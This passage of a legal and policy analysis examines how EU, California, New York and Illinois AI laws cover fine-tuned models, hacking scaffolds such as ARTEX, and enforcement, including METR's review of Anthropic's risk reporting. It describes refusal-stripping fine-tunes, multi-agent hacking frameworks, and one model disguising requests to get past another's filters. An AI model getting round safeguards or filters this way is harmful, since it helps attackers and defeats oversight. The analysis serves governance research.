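The narrow reading seems better. If the original developer's computing counted toward a fine-tuner's total, anyone who trained a frontier model would automatically meet the condition about what "the person has used", and those words would add nothing. The Legislature also wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The rule that counts fine-tuning still has a purpose under the narrow reading, because it stops a developer from staying under the threshold by splitting its own training into stages.

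But the broad reading has some support. The counting rule refers to "a preceding foundation model", not to the developer's own preceding model. The narrow reading also leaves a gap, as the second row of the table shows. The combined training totals 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so the result is a frontier model, but neither company used enough computing to be a frontier developer.

New York uses the same definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine reads them as excluding companies that "only use, deploy, license, host, or build applications on top of" other developers' models. That list doesn't mention fine-tuning, so it doesn't settle the question for a company that changes the weights. The New York State Senate text defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so several companies that split a training run to avoid the law might still count as one developer.

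If the narrow reading is right, a small fine-tuner can release a much more dangerous version of a frontier model without publishing a transparency report. The original developer doesn't have to publish one either, because the duty applies when a frontier developer deploys a model, and someone else is deploying the modified version.

### The sentence New York left out

Incident reports raise a similar problem. Suppose someone downloads a frontier model, fine-tunes it to run warehouse robots and loses control of it, and a worker dies. A developer must report a critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", but it's unclear whether the modified copy still counts as one of the original developer's models.

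When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she issued a memo describing changes she had agreed with lawmakers. One would let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge in incident reports, "if any", on frontier models that an unaffiliated third party had changed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reproduces the memo.

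The memo assumes that the frontier developer, not the third party, files the report. The words "if any" leave open whether the developer has to file one. A developer could use them to argue that some incidents with modified models fall outside the duty, but planning for reports on such incidents would make little sense if the duty never covered them.

The amendment that New York's governor signed in March 2026 requires a frontier developer to report incidents with "its frontier models". In the New York State Senate's text, neither the definitions nor the reporting section has a special rule for modified models. The closest provision is in the section on violations, which preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for the harm.

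The omission probably makes little practical difference. The required report is short, and the law doesn't stop a developer from writing that it never had access to the modified weights. The 72-hour deadline already allows for limited knowledge, because the period starts only once the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. The law would have been more useful if it had stated whether a modified copy remains the original developer's model. A court could consult the memo on that question, but the memo isn't part of the law.

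In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, the lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025) read the memo as letting companies limit their liability by separating what they controlled from what third parties did. Their reading goes further than the memo, which mentions only the limits of the developer's knowledge. The enacted right to blame someone else is closer to what they describe, but it applies only to large developers and doesn't excuse them from reporting.

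One of the four kinds of critical safety incident is an "unauthorized" modification of a model's weights that causes death or injury. A developer that releases an open-weight model under a licence allowing changes has authorised most modifications in advance. If the licence forbids removing the safeguards, someone who removes them may be acting without authorisation, but the definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't settle this. The warehouse death would probably have to qualify as a loss of control instead.

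### On the developer's servers or on someone else's

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through a programming interface. The customer uploads examples, the developer's computers do the training, and the customer gets access to a private version of the model without holding the weights. The European Commission decides case by case who counts as the modifier in this arrangement, and considers control over the weights an important factor.

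If the developer keeps that control, the Commission may treat the developer as the one modifying the model. The fine-tuning would then be part of the model's lifecycle, and the developer would have to include it in its continuous risk assessment. A developer with ten thousand customers can't fully test every private version. It could instead limit the data and computing power that customers may use, then test the most dangerous version it can produce within those limits.

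SB 53 may lead to the same result. Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so a developer that hosts a customer's heavily fine-tuned version is arguably itself deploying a substantially modified model.

With downloaded weights, the modifier has the control and the original developer has almost none:

| | Fine-tuning through the developer's interface | Fine-tuning of downloaded weights |
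|---|---|---|
| Who can see the training data? | Developer and customer | Modifier |
| Who can limit the amount of fine-tuning? | Developer | Nobody except the modifier |
| Who can test the modified weights directly? | Developer | Modifier, and anyone the modifier gives them to |
| Can the developer withdraw the result? | Yes | No |
| Who is the modifier in EU law? | Possibly the developer | The person who fine-tunes |

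Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, write that a developer can use its interface to check whether customers are training on data about biological or chemical weapons, screen customers before giving them access, and cut them off if they damage the safeguards. Customers may be able to evade these checks by hiding the purpose of their fine-tuning.

None of these measures works once people have downloaded the weights. A recall would remove the official download, but not the copies people already have or the versions they have fine-tuned. If cheap fine-tuning turns out to make a model dangerous, the developer of a hosted model can switch off fine-tuning the same day, while the developer of an open-weight model can do little more than warn people.

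Someone who fine-tunes a model and holds its weights may be better placed to find and fix the problems they cause than a customer who fine-tunes it through an interface. It therefore makes sense to hold the developer responsible for hosted fine-tuning and to give the modifier more responsibility when the weights are public, although modifiers of public weights are also the hardest to find.

### Should modifiers have duties of their own?

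Williams and colleagues compare three approaches: regulating modifiers directly, making the original developer guard against modifications, and relying on voluntary guidance and negligence law. They also count people who build scaffolds as downstream developers. They wrote in March 2025, before the Commission published its guidelines.

The main reason to regulate modifiers directly is that a regulator could then act against whoever created the danger. If all the duties belong to the original developer, another company can strip out a model's safeguards and sell the result, and the regulator can pursue only the original developer. With direct duties, honest modifiers would also know what regulators expect of them. Even a simple registration rule would let regulators know who is modifying which models.

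The case against placing these duties on modifiers starts with how many there are, from individuals to large corporations all over the world. Compliance would cost small companies proportionately more, and some would give up or ignore the rules. There may also be too few people who can do a serious safety assessment. And a modifier may know little about the original model, which makes it hard to tell whether a change has weakened a safeguard.

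Williams and colleagues also found verifiable cases of actual harm "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it's difficult to prove that a particular modification caused a particular harm. This scarcity is a reason for caution about broad duties, but a weak one for models that could cause a catastrophe, since waiting for evidence would mean waiting for the first catastrophe.

If the original developer is responsible for whatever its customers do, it may forbid useful modifications or store far more of their data than it needs. For open-weight models, most of the possible controls are impractical. Negligence law lets regulators avoid writing detailed rules in advance, but it applies only after someone has been harmed, and the victim would have to prove what went wrong inside a model that only the companies understand.

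Aviation offers one way to share the work. A company that wants to fit new winglets to an approved type of aircraft must get a supplemental certificate, which covers how the change affects the whole aircraft. Minor changes face much lighter requirements. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI, in which whoever modifies a model would show that the original developer's safety argument still holds.

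A modifier would first need to read that argument, but in the EU the full version is in the confidential Model Report. A duty on modifiers would therefore have to come with a duty on original developers to share the relevant parts, such as which kinds of fine-tuning they had tested and which would invalidate their conclusions.

### Is computing the right measure?

Even if modifiers should have duties, the amount of computing they use may be a bad way to decide which ones. The European Commission calls training computing an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It is a worse proxy for the risk that a modification adds, because some of the most dangerous changes take little computing. Removing a model's refusals, for example, can take far less than any threshold the Commission has considered. A company that uses a hundred times as much to teach a model Finnish law has probably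 added no serious risk.

The counting rules make the measure even less reliable. A modifier can train a model on answers from a much more capable one, a technique called distillation. If the answers aren't public, the Commission counts the computing used to generate them when deciding whether a model carries systemic risk. It doesn't count the computing used to train the more capable model, although that is where the new ability comes from. Williams and colleagues add that a modifier could stop just short of a computing threshold or restructure its training to use less computing.

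Pacchiardi and colleagues would rather look at how the modified model behaves. A tester could compare the original and modified models' scores across a range of abilities, or check whether they give the same answers to the same questions. This gets much closer to what matters, but it takes so much testing that the modifier would have to do much of an assessment just to find out whether one was required. The method also has no natural cut-off, and Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the choice of one to policymakers.

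One advantage of using computing power as the test is that a company can work out how much it will use before it starts fine-tuning. For documentation duties, where the main concern is how much new data went into a model, the one-third threshold is a sensible way to spare thousands of small businesses from them, but it is much harder to defend as the test for safety duties.

Williams and colleagues propose a better test for deciding when someone who modifies a model should have duties. The modifier of an already regulated model would have duties if it had knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards, or had other reasons to believe that the modification could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the original developer, much better results on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of computing power. The modifier would then have to register and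 show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken effective measures against it.

They suggest 10% of the regime's own threshold as a possible starting figure for heavy computing. In the EU that would be 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the one-third line for the model trained with 3 × 10^26. The 1% fine-tune would use three times the suggested figure, but a high figure would be only one sign of risk, and the modifier could still show that its changes were harmless.

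The question about safeguards would catch the cheap removal of refusals that the one-third line misses. It depends on people admitting what they did, so it wouldn't stop a criminal who fine-tunes a model in private. The original developer's testing before release has to cover that case. The question would work much better for a company that openly sells an "uncensored" version of a frontier model, because a regulator can find that company and read its advertising.

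## When someone else builds an agent or tool around the model

Fine-tuning a model produces new weights that testers can examine and uses computing that regulators can measure. A scaffold leaves the weights unchanged. The programmer in the hypothetical case did no training, so neither the European one-third threshold nor the American threshold of 10^26 operations could apply to the agent software, and there is no new model to document.

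A scaffold often works with any model that accepts the same request format, so a single release can put many developers' risk assessments out of date on the same day. With a fine-tuned copy of Kimi, by contrast, it's clear whose assessment might be undermined. Six scaffolds and twenty models make 120 combinations, and the gain may differ in each. A combination can also become dangerous when a developer releases a stronger model and people use it with an existing scaffold.

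### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

ARTEX, an open-source hacking tool released in July 2026, is a close real counterpart to the programmer's software. *Son pedigree est déjà bien chargé* (Baba Aissa, 2026) says it comes from China. An AI-written summary published by Le Fil IA (2026) under the same headline describes ARTEX as a layer that connects to existing models such as Claude and DeepSeek. A planning module divides the work among several agents, which scan a network, exploit flaws, collect passwords and try another route when one fails. A human operator directs them and takes over at decisive moments.

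Attackers reportedly used ARTEX against the European Commission. According to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026), the first signs of the attack appeared on 22 October, and it disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. The Commission confirmed that the attack involved a publicly available AI tool but didn't name it. It found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data. A week earlier, the FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using ARTEX, and that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

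On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", which are scaffolds originally built for authorised security testing. ARTEX was getting the most attention, and the NCSC named five others. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models without permission.

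The NCSC found that the attackers weren't exploiting any new kind of weakness and that the agents were using tools a typical attacker could already get. But it called the result "an uplift in capability" because the frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. A developer could perhaps keep its assessment if it had accepted the hacking risk because its model revealed no new flaws, but it would have more trouble keeping an assessment that assumed attacks would be slow or expensive.

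YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports that the Dutch cybersecurity agency used ARTEX in its own lab to take over a server running GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, in 35 minutes for €2. The server's software was outdated, so the test is good evidence that exploiting old flaws has become cheap, but it doesn't show whether ARTEX can defeat a well-defended network.

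### Two routes in EU law

The Code's safety chapter covers providers of models, "and not AI systems", so it places no duty on the person who writes a scaffold. But the model's provider may have to reassess the model once it learns that people are integrating it in a materially different way. A Signatory that watches code repositories could have found ARTEX in July. After the FBI's warning in November, no Signatory with a compatible model could easily claim to be unaware of ARTEX.

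The Code requires each company to assess the risks "stemming from the model", meaning its own. The provider might argue that blocking ARTEX would achieve nothing because attackers would switch to a rival's model, but the requirement applies even if that is true, as it could well be. The Code also suggests safeguards that could help with other people's agents, including tools that outsiders can use to reduce risk and ways to identify which model an agent is running on. Identification would be useful after an attack like the one on the Commission, since public accounts of it name the scaffold but not the model.

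The AI Act's rules for AI systems are a second route, and they apply to the builder. A company that sells a finished agent under its own name is the provider of an AI system, but it must monitor the system and report serious incidents under Articles 72 and 73 only if the system is high-risk. That category covers uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or running safety components of a water supply, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

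Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", which Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act defines as the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Capability isn't part of the test, so if a company's new scaffold doubles a model's hacking ability but the company sells the agent for tidying up code, the agent isn't high-risk and the company has no duty under Article 72 to monitor it.

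Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they happened. The reporting deadlines largely match the Code's, including the two-day deadline for critical infrastructure.

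These duties will have little practical effect for another year. Most of the Act has applied since August 2026, but Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists two start dates for the high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 25 determines who counts as the provider when one company changes another's system. A company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A business that turns a general agent into a recruitment tool therefore takes on these duties, but one that only makes the agent more capable does not. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and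 its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. This agreement is designed to inform the system's provider about the model, not to inform the model's developer about the scaffold.

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. A scaffold published without a model may not be an AI system, because the Act defines one by its ability to infer outputs from inputs, and the model does most of the inferring. Article 25 also exempts people who publish tools under an open-source licence from its requirement for a written agreement.

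### Application builders in the state laws

The American rules are simpler. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's law to mean that companies that only build on other developers' models aren't frontier developers, and the definitions in California and Illinois lead to the same result. A company that hadn't trained a frontier model would owe these states no report, even if it earned billions from the world's most capable hacking agent.

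SB 53 covers the model's developer, and its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for combination with other software. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from such a combination if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". New York's law has the same exclusion.

A developer might try to use this exclusion when somebody else's scaffold supplied the decisive gain. Suppose testers run two models on ten practice networks, once in a simple loop and once in a new scaffold, and count how many networks each combination takes over:

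| | Simple loop | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Older, weaker model | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Frontier model | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The frontier model took over no networks without the scaffold, and the scaffold took over only one with the weaker model, so both the scaffold and the frontier model were decisive. The exclusion depends on whether the model contributed materially, regardless of whether the scaffold contributed more. A model that chose the targets and wrote the attack code would almost certainly have contributed materially.

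The developer's argument would be stronger if the weaker model had taken over seven networks with the same scaffold, because the frontier model would have added only one. A court might decide that a contribution a weaker model could also have made wasn't material. But the statute's text gives some reason to doubt this. In a neighbouring exclusion, the California Legislature excuses dangerous information that is publicly accessible from "a source other than a foundation model". The Legislature evidently considered substitutes there, but didn't let a developer point to another foundation model. The exclusion for other software doesn't mention substitutes.

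The exclusion would clearly apply if criminals caused $2 billion in damage with ordinary ransomware and used a frontier model only to translate the ransom note. It would probably rarely excuse a developer whose model was running the agent. It may also add little to the law, because the main definition already requires the developer's activity to "materially contribute" to the harm.

The definition's condition on human oversight could matter more. A cyberattack counts only if the model acted "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If Le Fil IA's description of ARTEX is right, a person directs the agents and takes over at decisive moments, so an ARTEX attack that caused $2 billion in damage might fall outside the definition. The same attack would count if a later version of the software no longer needed that person's help. This seems a poor way to separate the cases,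 since the victims suffer the same loss.

### Three cases

The following cases take place in 2028, after the rules for Annex III systems and all three state laws have begun to apply. Unless otherwise stated, the model's developer has signed the Code and is a large frontier developer in the United States.

#### A commercial agent on a hosted model

A company in Lyon sells an agent that maintains office computer networks. In February it lets the agent keep shared notes and run several copies of itself at once. In the company's tests, the agent now gets into nine of ten practice networks, up from two.

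The company is the provider of an AI system, but maintaining ordinary office networks isn't a high-risk use, so it has no duties under Articles 72 and 73. It also doesn't have to tell the model's developer about its tests. The developer might notice the change in the agent's requests or read about it in the company's advertising. The developer could then buy the product and test it. If the results materially undermined the developer's reasons for accepting the hacking risk, it would have to do a new assessment, and it could limit the company's access in the meantime.

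Now suppose the Lyon company advertises the same agent to water utilities for controlling safety valves. The agent becomes high-risk, and the company must monitor it. If a utility decides on its own to use the agent this way, Article 25 makes the utility the provider. On Monday 6 March, the agent opens the wrong valves and permanently disables a treatment plant. The system's provider learns that day that the agent was responsible, so it must report to the national authority by 8 March. The model's developer learns of its model's involvement on 9 March and must report to the AI Office by 11 March.

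No state law imposes any duty on the Lyon company or the utility. The developer doesn't have to publish a new transparency report, because it hasn't deployed a new or modified model. The developer would have to report the valve failure as a critical safety incident if loss of control of the model had killed or injured someone. If the failure did only $40 million in damage and hurt nobody, the developer probably wouldn't have to report anything.

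#### An anonymous open-source scaffold

The programmer in the hypothetical case publishes the agent software under a false name. Even if the authorities identified the programmer, they could enforce almost nothing under the AI Act, since the software is free and hacking isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Criminal law would apply to whoever used the software in an attack, and in some countries perhaps to the programmer.

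The provider of a hosted model can download a published scaffold, test its model in it, and search its traffic for the scaffold's typical requests. If an attacker uses resold access, the provider may still see the attack, but the account belongs to the reseller, who can open another when the provider closes it. The provider of an open-weight model can run the same test. Either provider may have to reassess its model, but the open-weight provider cannot act directly on the result and can do little more than publish a warning.

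In the three states, the developer doesn't have to report the discovery itself, and the harm in the NCSC's cases would usually fall well short of a critical safety incident. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes downtime in some cases and a foothold inside the victim's network in others. That might be a "serious cybersecurity breach" under the Code, but it is far from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If the attackers used a cheap open model trained with less than 10^26 operations, SB 53 wouldn't require a report even after a catastrophe. It only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

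#### Several developers' models in one system

A company sells an agent that uses a hosted model from developer A to plan, a hosted model from developer B to write and run commands, and a downloaded model from developer C to check the results. Each developer used 6 × 10^25 operations to train its model.

All three models exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so each developer has to assess its own model. The Code counts access to other AI systems among a model's affordances, so A has to consider what its model can do with the help of B's. But A sees only plans, B sees commands without the reasons for them, and C sees nothing. Each might honestly conclude that its model was doing harmless work. The Code encourages the three developers to cooperate, but no measure requires them to jointly test the combination.

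None of the models is a frontier model in the United States. Their training adds up to 1.8 × 10^26 operations, but the state laws count the computing used to train each model separately. Someone could argue that the whole agent is a single model under SB 53's broad definition. Even then, the company that assembled the agent didn't train it, so it would be hard to call that company a frontier developer.

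If each model were instead above 10^26 operations, all three developers would have reporting duties. More than one model can materially contribute to the same harm, so all three might have to report the same catastrophe. If each blamed the other two, though, there might be no report at first. The deception category covers a model that deceives "its frontier developer", so it apparently doesn't cover B's model disguising a request to get past A's filters.

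| Case | Model's provider in the EU | Builder in the EU | Model's developer in the three states | Builder in the three states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial agent on a hosted model | Reassess if it learns of a change that undermines its justification; report serious incidents | Monitor and report incidents only if the agent is high-risk | Report critical safety incidents; no new assessment | No duties |
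| Anonymous open-source scaffold | Same duties, but little control if the weights are public | Almost certainly no duties | Report critical safety incidents if the model is a frontier model | No duties |
| Several developers' models | Each provider assesses its own model, as far as it knows about the combination | Monitor and report incidents only if the system is high-risk | No duties if each model is below 10^26 operations; otherwise each developer reports | No duties |

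The state deadlines differ, but the answers in the table are otherwise the same in California, New York and Illinois.

### Who should keep watch?

The case for relying on model providers is that they can test a model without its safeguards, change the safeguards for every customer at once, and see a great deal of misuse. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that low-risk and high-risk attackers now differed in "orchestration", roughly how well they organised the model's work, rather than in technical skill. Organising that work is also much of what a scaffold does. Anthropic used the results to update its filters and its detection of risky behaviour. The California Legislature also expected developers to play a large part, writing in its findings that collective safety depends partly on their "taking due care".

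But a provider can monitor only its own customers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic's data therefore probably understates what the most capable attackers do. The NCSC's finding about cheap open models fits this concern.

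Builders know more about their own software than any model provider can. The Lyon company knew about the jump from two networks to nine as soon as it finished its tests. Organisations that run agents are also well placed to stop them. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the NCSC urged organisations to limit what agents can access, monitor what they do and keep the ability to shut them down. But that advice was about agents that misbehave, and it doesn't address a user who wants the agent to attack.

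A monitoring duty for everyone who writes agent software would have the same problems as a broad duty on everyone who fine-tunes. It would make more sense to require a company that sells agents to tell the model's developer when its own tests show a large gain in a dangerous ability. The Lyon company would only have to send one email, and the developer would get the evidence it needs under the Code.

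The EU has already gone beyond the high-risk category for one kind of harm. Its omnibus bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, including systems that can foreseeably do so and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. According to the recitals, providers that keep control of a system might have to follow reports of misuse, and what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on whether the system is open-source. Hacking is harder to regulate this way because the same agent can defend a network or attack it, but the ban shows that a builder's duties need not depend on Annex III.

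Governments hear from victims whichever model the attacker used, and one public laboratory could test a new scaffold with twenty models so that twenty developers don't each have to do it. The Dutch test suggests that individual runs can cost very little, although testing many combinations carefully would take far more staff time. Governments' main weakness is speed. ARTEX came out in July, and the NCSC saw attacks rise from September but published its report in late November. A developer watching code repositories could have started testing four months earlier.

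Most of this work should probably stay with model providers, since only they can change a hosted model's safeguards. Governments could help most by testing public scaffolds and sharing the results, especially for open-weight models, whose developers can see so little of how they are used. When Signatories identify risks, the Code already requires them to take into account relevant information from the AI Office, its scientific panel and other initiatives endorsed by the AI Office for this purpose, such as the international network of AI safety institutes. The Code doesn't name national cybersecurity agencies, but a Signatory that read the NCSC's report would have learned that attackers were combining models with new scaffolds, and would have to consider whether its assessment still held.

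## Who checks, and with what powers

Suppose the company in the hypothetical case learns about the programmer's agent software but doesn't retest its model or update its documents, which still describe a model that gets lost halfway through a network. Outsiders would find this hard to spot, because there would be no test results to examine. Someone would have to suspect the failure and have the power to investigate it.

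In the EU, a regulator can demand a company's documents and test the model itself. California relies mostly on lawsuits by its attorney general. New York adds a specialised office that can write rules, and Illinois will use private auditors.

### The AI Office's powers

Only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. Under Article 89, downstream providers can complain to the AI Office that a model's provider has broken the Act. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. Article 90 doesn't restrict the source of the risk, so a dangerous new scaffold could justify an alert even if the model hadn't changed.

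The AI Office can then use three powers, each stronger than the last:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation that the Act requires and any further information it needs to check compliance. In the hypothetical case, it could ask what the company knew about the agent software, when it knew, and what it did next.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents don't settle the matter or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The company must give access through a programming interface or by other technical means, which can include source code. The evaluators could run the model in the programmer's software and see whether it takes over the network.
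3. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. To order safeguards, it first needs an evaluation that raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk.

The Commission's general power under Article 93 to make a provider comply covers Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and authorised representatives, but oddly not Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Commission can still fine a company for breaching Article 55, but it can't use this power to order a new risk assessment. It would have to evaluate the model or rely on the threat of a fine.

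Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's substantive rules, gives misleading answers, refuses access to the model or ignores a measure the Commission has requested. It must take into account any commitments the company made under a code of practice, so a Signatory that followed the Code in good faith can expect more lenient treatment. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

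These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. It's unclear whether the Commission could fine a company for a failure that began and ended in the year before that date, when the duties applied but it couldn't yet issue fines. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, even though people are still writing new scaffolds for those models.

The AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are the main public sign of enforcement so far. The requests concern incidents rather than a failure to reassess a released model, and they aren't findings that either company broke the law. But if the AI Office made them formally under Article 91, a company could be fined for a misleading answer.

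### Penalties in California and New York

California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, depending on its severity, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. The penalty section covers large frontier developers that fail to publish a required document, fail to report an incident, make a forbidden false statement or break their own safety frameworks. Only the last of these could directly cover a failure to monitor a released model.

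Suppose a company commits in its framework to search code repositories every month and run a new test whenever it finds a much better scaffold, but then skips the searches for six months. If a court treats this as one violation, the maximum penalty is $1 million. If it treats each month as a separate violation, the maximum is $6 million. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If the company had not committed to the searches in its framework, it would face no penalty for skipping them.

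New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the first fine as "starting at" $1 million, which seems less likely in a law modelled on California's. Here too, the penalties apply only to large developers. The act bars smaller frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but Davis Polk points out that it provides no way to enforce that ban against them.

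The table shows the highest penalties for companies of different sizes, treating a euro and a dollar as equal. It assumes that each company has models covered by the laws.

| Yearly revenue | EU maximum | California, one violation | New York, first violation | New York, later violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 15 million | None | None | None |
| 2 billion | 60 million | 1 million | 1 million | 3 million |
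| 20 billion | 600 million | 1 million | 1 million | 3 million |

For the largest company, the California penalty is 0.005% of yearly revenue. Testing a frontier model thoroughly might well cost more than that. Such a company probably worries more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the money, so the law may still work, but only if somebody finds out about the violation.

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services has a better chance of finding out. It will monitor compliance, review incident reports and assessment summaries, and pass reports to the attorney general when it thinks that appropriate. Large developers will fund the office under a formula the state sets, so it shouldn't depend entirely on the general budget. It can also adopt regulations "as needed", a power that California didn't give the agency in charge of SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the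 department may try to lead on AI as it has on cybersecurity, which it has regulated for almost a decade.

The office's own penalties are small. It can charge a large developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, for failing to file a correct disclosure statement or pay its share of the costs. If a developer violates its safety framework, enforcement is up to the attorney general. Private citizens can't sue under the act.

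Employees may be the most likely source of evidence in any of these jurisdictions, since they know which tests the company didn't run. SB 53 prohibits companies from retaliating against people who report catastrophic risks and requires anonymous reporting channels. Davis Polk notes that New York's act has no whistleblower protections. This difference may matter less than it seems, since most of the affected companies have large offices in California.

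### What the Illinois auditors will examine

Of the three states, only Illinois requires someone outside the company to check its work. *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026), published in the trade magazine GovTech, describes the requirement as a yearly independent audit of safety practices. The auditor will examine whether a large developer has followed its published framework and met the act's reporting duties.

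Some of those duties arise after release. An auditor could check whether the company reported every critical safety incident and published a transparency report for each substantial modification. Any further checks on released models depend on the company's framework. If the framework promises to retest them every three months, the auditor can ask for twelve months of test records. A promise to monitor models "as appropriate" is much harder to audit, and if the framework doesn't mention released models, the auditor has no further commitments to check.

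An auditor can also find that a company fully complied with a poor procedure. In the hypothetical case, the company might have promised to rerun its old hacking test each quarter and done so using its old scaffold. It would pass that part of the audit even though everyone else knew the model was dangerous.

Still, an audit should catch plain neglect, which California has no reliable way to detect. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that SB 53 holds companies to their commitments but has "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first Illinois audits can't begin to fill that gap until 2028.

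### What an outside check of Anthropic found

The best recent evidence on self-reporting comes from Anthropic, which invited METR to check its work on how much AI speeds up the company's own research. This is a different question from what a released model can do when others use it. But like any developer writing a risk assessment, Anthropic held nearly all the evidence and chose how to summarise it.

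In its public August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version that METR read was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

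The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

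Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluding from the published evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

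This does not show that Anthropic lied, because the research speed is very hard to measure. Most of the METR team put it at about twice the earlier rate, but they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. An attorney general who called the August statement misleading under SB 53 would probably lose, because the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. But the public version left out a doubt that readers needed to know about, and it put the company on the more convenient side of its own threshold. A developer deciding whether a new scaffold has "materially undermined" its safety case will also be tempted to leave out doubts and reach the more convenient conclusion.

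Anthropic also limited what the public could learn from the check by redacting most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that outsiders would find the work harder to check, but said that the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their own research. The concern about rivals is serious, because faster AI research elsewhere is one of the risks in question. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and readers can't tell whether that is the case here.

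In an earlier review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. They state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

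Anthropic deserves some credit, since it gave outsiders access and they criticised it in public. But it could have refused, and other companies still can. No American regulator could have forced it to show METR the private report. The AI Office could demand a similar document under Article 91 of the EU AI Act if it needed the document to check compliance.

### The accusations against OpenAI

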